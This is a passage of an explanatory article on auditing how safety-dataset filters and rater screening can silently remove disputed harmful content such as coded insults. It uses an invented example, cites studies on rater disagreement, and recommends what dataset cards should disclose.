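| Changing the policy | Alloula and colleagues measured the steerability of LLM judges | Testing a whole pipeline this way |

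In *DefVerify*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) compared the two ends of the pipeline, the written definition and the trained classifier. They broke the published definitions of six hate-speech datasets into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether a stereotype is enough to count as hate speech. They then trained two small language models on each dataset and tested them on their extended version of HateCheck, a collection of clear-cut examples. Because the examples were easy, they expected at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition covered.

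Most of the models did not perform well. Those trained on HateXplain missed most of the hate speech. Another dataset's definition of hate speech excludes attacks on white people, yet models trained on it flagged such attacks as hate speech. In that dataset, 746 of the 1,140 training posts containing "white" were labeled "hate", and many posts with the word expressed white superiority. The labels may have been correct, but the models could have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of hate.

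This test can show that a classifier doesn't follow its definition, but it can't show which filter caused the mismatch, because Khurana and colleagues started from finished datasets. HateCheck also contains little implicit hate, so a classifier could pass and still miss coded insults.

### The audit on 1,000 posts

In the invented dataset, all five raters flag the 100 open insults, but only A and B flag the 200 coded ones. Suppose one builder drops every post the raters disagree on, and a second removes raters who match the majority on less than 85% of posts. The second builder's rule removes A and B.

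| Kind of post | Posts at the start | Harmful votes per post at the start | Posts left after dropping disputes | Posts left after screening raters | Harmful votes per post after screening raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 100 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 100 | 3 of 3 |
| Coded insults | 200 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 200 | 0 of 3 |
| Everything else | 700 | 0 of 5 | 700 | 700 | 0 of 3 |

The row for coded insults shows the problem in both cases. The first builder lost all the posts, and the second kept the posts but lost all the "harmful" votes on them. The audit also keeps votes because counting removed posts alone would have missed the second loss.

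The usual summary figures look perfect. Alpha is 1.0 after either filter, and a classifier trained on either version can score 100% on test posts that went through the same filter. Scoring it on the unfiltered sample doesn't help if the builder uses majority labels, because the majority called the coded insults harmless. Accuracy would again be 100%, and kappa between the classifier and the majority would be 1.0. Even with correct labels, overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect a rare kind of harmful post. If the policy banned coded insults and only 20 of 1,000 posts contained them, a classifier that missed all 20 but labeled the rest correctly would still be 98% accurate.

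Filtering can also partly cause a rise in agreement. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), a study of software that shows shoppers in new clothes, reports that average alpha rose from 0.286 to 0.550 after cleaning. The cleaning removed raters who often disagreed with the majority, then discarded questionnaires with an alpha of 0.4 or less, cutting the number of ratings from about 1.15 million to 432,000. Some of the removed ratings were surely careless, but dropping the questionnaires with the lowest agreement would have raised the average anyway.

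A builder can fill in the row for coded insults in the table of losses only if someone has already recognised them as a separate kind of post. Counting by vote split would show that the first filter removed 200 posts with two harmful votes each, but that is expected of a filter designed to remove disputed posts. Someone has to read a sample of those posts to discover that they are all of one kind.

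Switching off one filter at a time can also fail when two steps have the same effect, so a builder has to switch them off together. For example, if the first builder keeps the disputed posts but still merges votes by majority, the coded insults return labeled "harmless", and the new classifier lets them through as the old one did. The effect appears only if the builder also replaces majority labels with soft labels.

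For step 6, the builder could add a sentence to the policy stating that coded insults count as insults. All 200 labels should then become "harmful" and no others should change. If C, D and E now flag the posts, the old policy was probably unclear. If they don't, they may not recognise the code, or may be applying their own standards instead of the rule.

### How many removed texts to relabel

Suppose the dataset has 100,000 posts in the same proportions, so that dropping disputed posts removes 20,000. The builder relabels a random 200 of these, each by one rater from a pool in which 40% share A and B's view, and 80 come back as harmful. The 95% interval is

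0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = 0.40 ± 0.068

or about 33% to 47%. By these raters' standards, the filter removed between about 6,600 and 9,400 harmful posts. Relabelling 800 posts instead of 200 would halve the width of the interval.

Smaller samples can still catch a badly broken filter. With 25 removals per reason, as in *ATCCaps*, a result of 40% would have an interval of roughly 21% to 59%. The *ATCCaps* inspectors judged all 25 sampled removals for noisy sound reasonable, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

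The interval accounts only for sampling error. If every relabeller had shared A's view, they would have marked all 200 posts harmful, and if every one had shared C's view, they would have marked none. If several raters labelled each post and could answer "the policy doesn't say", the builder could see that the 40% reflects a dispute over one kind of post and that the other 60% aren't clearly harmless.

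When a language model has assigned the labels, the builder should have people check samples of both the "safe" and the "unsafe" ones. For *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), people checked 76 chatbot replies that a model judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They disagreed with fewer than 2% of the "safe" verdicts but about 11% of the "unsafe" ones, so the judge was stricter than they were.

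### Inferring each rater's rules

An audit can show that raters disagree about coded insults without showing why. Oesterling and colleagues developed Annotator Policy Models, which infer each rater's working rules from their existing labels.

The method has two stages. In the first, software records which concepts appear in each text. For BeaverTails, GPT-4o listed words and phrases relevant to safety, and the researchers merged these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". They used embeddings to match each text with about ten concepts on average. The concepts describe what a text mentions, not whether it is harmful.

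In the second stage, a simple model learns which concepts lead a particular rater to answer "unsafe". One version is a logistic regression:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …))

Each c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The weights w can't be negative, so a concept can only raise the probability of "unsafe", and the starting value b makes a text with no relevant concepts count as safe. The other version is a list of rules, and matching any one of them makes a text unsafe. One rule inferred from the DICES conversations applies when someone presents false claims as fact and the chatbot responds kindly and changes the subject.

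The researchers first tested the method on labels from five language models. The inferred rules predicted 71 to 83% of new labels correctly, depending on the language model, the dataset and the version of the method. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 80%, but most of these scores were lower. The rule lists also found only 47 to 78% of the texts that the language models had labeled unsafe.

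Two further tests checked whether the rules captured the reasons for the labels. In one, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe, and in a separate run to treat drugs as safe. As expected, drug concepts stood out in the rules inferred from the first run, and weapon concepts in those from the second. In the other test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the rules relied on. In most cases, the language model that had labelled the original text then gave the edited text the label that the rules predicted. This test was imperfect because some edits only added a disclaimer.

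The team then compared the rules of each human rater in DICES with rules inferred from the experts' labels. An extra rule suggests where to look for the cause of a disagreement:

- If a rater's rule depends on what the *user* wrote, the rater has probably misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- If it concerns behaviour that the policy doesn't mention, the policy may be unclear. Some raters objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic, and the policy did not say whether that was acceptable.
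- If it separates groups of raters, their values may differ. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject. Millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

A person still has to interpret the rules. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what raters disagree about but not why, and they warn against using a group's rules to predict an individual's judgment.

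The method would help with the coded insults only if the list of concepts included them, and a list built from words that look relevant to safety might not. Even if it did, the method would show only that C's rules don't mention coded insults, not why C let them pass. But the builder would then know to ask C why. In the review process that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used, C would read A's explanation that the word stands in for a slur, then either withdraw the original label or stand by it.

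### Finding items that divide people

A random sample may contain few texts on which people disagree, so an audit also needs a way to find them. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a set of 150 such prompts for *PLURIHARMS*. They started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless to clearly harmful. Other models identified the harms and values in each of the resulting 62,612 prompts. A search algorithm then chose 150 that covered a wide range of harms and values, with 64% from the three middle levels of harm.

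The raters were 100 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, and each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. The researchers excluded another eight people for failing attention checks, which told raters to choose a number within a given range.

The intended harm levels correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, and raters disagreed more about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8 than about the rest. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

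Li and colleagues then tested how well models could predict a person's ratings of 50 prompts. Some models first saw 100 ratings by that person, and others saw the average ratings of the same 100 prompts. The table shows the average error in points on the 100-point scale.

| Model | Given the person's own ratings | Given average ratings | Given no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.5 | 25.6 | – |
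| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a safety model | 31.1 | 36.1 | – |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | – | – | 36.4 |
| WildGuard, yes or no | – | – | 40.3 |
| Random guessing | – | – | 38.6 |

Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings reduced its error by about a quarter, while giving it average ratings hardly helped. The researchers apparently scored all the predictions against individual ratings, so the middle column does not measure how well a model can predict the *average* judgment. Even a perfect prediction of the average would differ from many individuals' ratings. WildGuard's yes-or-no verdicts did worse than random guessing, partly because they can only fall at the ends of the scale, while most of the prompts came from the middle.

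Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. So a builder who wants more raters like A and B would probably learn more from how candidates label a few disputed posts than from their age or education.

Graded prompts could also show how far a filter has moved the boundary of harm. A builder could run the 11 versions of a prompt through classifiers trained with and without the filter, and compare the levels at which the two classifiers start flagging them. Nobody has tested this use, and in the original ratings, only American raters judged the prompts, all of which were in English.

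### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Evidence from the audit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater withdraws the label on review | Correct the label and, if the mistake recurs, retrain the rater |
| Unclear policy | Careful raters disagree until a new sentence settles the question | Rewrite the rule and relabel every affected item |
| Differing values | Raters understand the rule and one another's reasons but still disagree | Choose a decision rule and publish it |

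To avoid treating an unusual opinion as an error, a builder can require independent evidence of careless work before removing a rater. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, describes a process that never removes raters for disagreement alone. They must also show another warning sign, such as giving identical scores to every aspect of a video. A and B would pass this process, though it was strict enough to remove 107 of 459 raters.

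After rewriting an unclear rule, the builder has to return to the texts that earlier filters removed. If the new policy bans coded insults, the first builder can't apply it by correcting labels, because the dataset no longer contains any coded insults.

When raters' values differ, soft labels can preserve the split and jury learning can make the choice of raters explicit. But a platform still has to leave a post up or take it down, so someone has to set a decision rule. The rule might give a policy team the final say, or treat a post as harmful if 40% of a balanced panel flags it. The builder should publish the rule and the number of labels that depend on it. In the invented dataset, 200 of the 1,000 labels depend on whether the rule is the 40% cut-off or a majority vote.

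### What an audit costs

Relabelling can be fairly cheap. The raters for *PLURIHARMS* earned $15 an hour and took a median of 65 minutes, which works out to about 11 cents per rating, including time spent on questionnaires. At that rate, having five people relabel 200 removed posts would cost about $110 before platform fees. Raters applying a long policy would need training and more time.

To test six filters, a builder needs to train at least seven classifiers, one with the full pipeline and one with each filter switched off. This is manageable for small models. Pretraining a large language model again to test one word list is usually too expensive, so the builder would have to use a smaller model and assume that the result holds for the large one.

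The audit also exposes people to harmful text that a filter had removed, and using five raters instead of one multiplies that exposure by five. For *Dialectics of Alignment*, three of the researchers read the material themselves, knowing what it would contain. This spares outside workers but leaves the judgment to a small group with similar training. Recruiting only people who agree to see such material, as Rastogi and colleagues did, protects others but narrows the pool. A builder can limit the exposure by deciding in advance how precise the estimate needs to be and relabelling only as many texts as that requires.

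A builder can't always keep every removed item. The law forbids keeping some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, and privacy rules may require deleting personal data. In those cases, the builder can record how many items were removed and their category. *TSHA* similarly releases only a description of some sensitive items that can't be redistributed.

### What researchers disclose

Outsiders can repeat an audit only if the builder reports what happened to the data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 labelling tasks. The survey used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. On a test set of 72 tasks from other papers, the model matched the agreed human answers about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people matched each other.

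The papers gave the source of the raters for 90% of tasks and the number of items for 86%. But they mentioned rater training for only 19% of tasks and made adequate guidelines available for 34%.

Disclosure of quality control was also poor, and improved in only some respects.

| Share of labelling tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers report filtering or checking labels after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
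| Papers report no method for resolving disagreement | 77.4% | 75.6% |
| Papers report majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Papers report discussion until raters agree | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Papers report soft labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |

About 60% of all tasks had no reported measure of agreement between raters. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a task with a single rater has no disagreement to measure, and some researchers may have used methods that they didn't mention. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling or evaluation, and such papers may describe it more fully than others, which would make the figure too low. The survey covers all kinds of language tasks, but reporting was not systematically better in papers on subjective topics, including hate speech.

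In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions about researchers' data and labelling. Reporting of these details had already been improving, and the survey found no clear jump afterwards. Papers that introduced datasets included more of these details than papers that used human labels to evaluate models.

### What a dataset card should state

Some builders already disclose part of what an audit needs. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which presents a dataset of human preferences, reports removing 38% of its samples, 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific and 15% because raters could not agree. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), the builders replaced each item whose labels they couldn't reconcile, so the size of the finished dataset doesn't show how many disputed items they dropped.

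Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the details about raters and guidelines in the list below, and extending the same standard to labels from language models. The entries on losses and alternative rules follow from the audit. A card for a safety dataset should state:

- the full written policy, with any changes made during labelling
- the source of the texts and every filter in the order used, including word lists and cut-offs
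- how many texts each filter removed or replaced, by type of harm, group mentioned and vote split
- how the builder recruited, trained, paid and screened raters, how many labelled each item, and any background that bears on their judgments
- how many raters the builder removed, for what reasons, and how the labels would change if they had stayed
- each rater's votes under an anonymous code, or the vote shares if privacy rules that out
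- the rule for merging votes, who chose it, and how many labels would differ under another rule
- agreement between raters before and after each filter
- for labels from a language model, the exact model, prompt and settings, and how people checked its verdicts
- what share of a random sample of removed texts people judged harmful, with the interval

For the builder who dropped disputed posts, the third entry would read, "200 of 1,000 posts were removed. All 200 were coded insults, and each had two of five votes for 'harmful.'"
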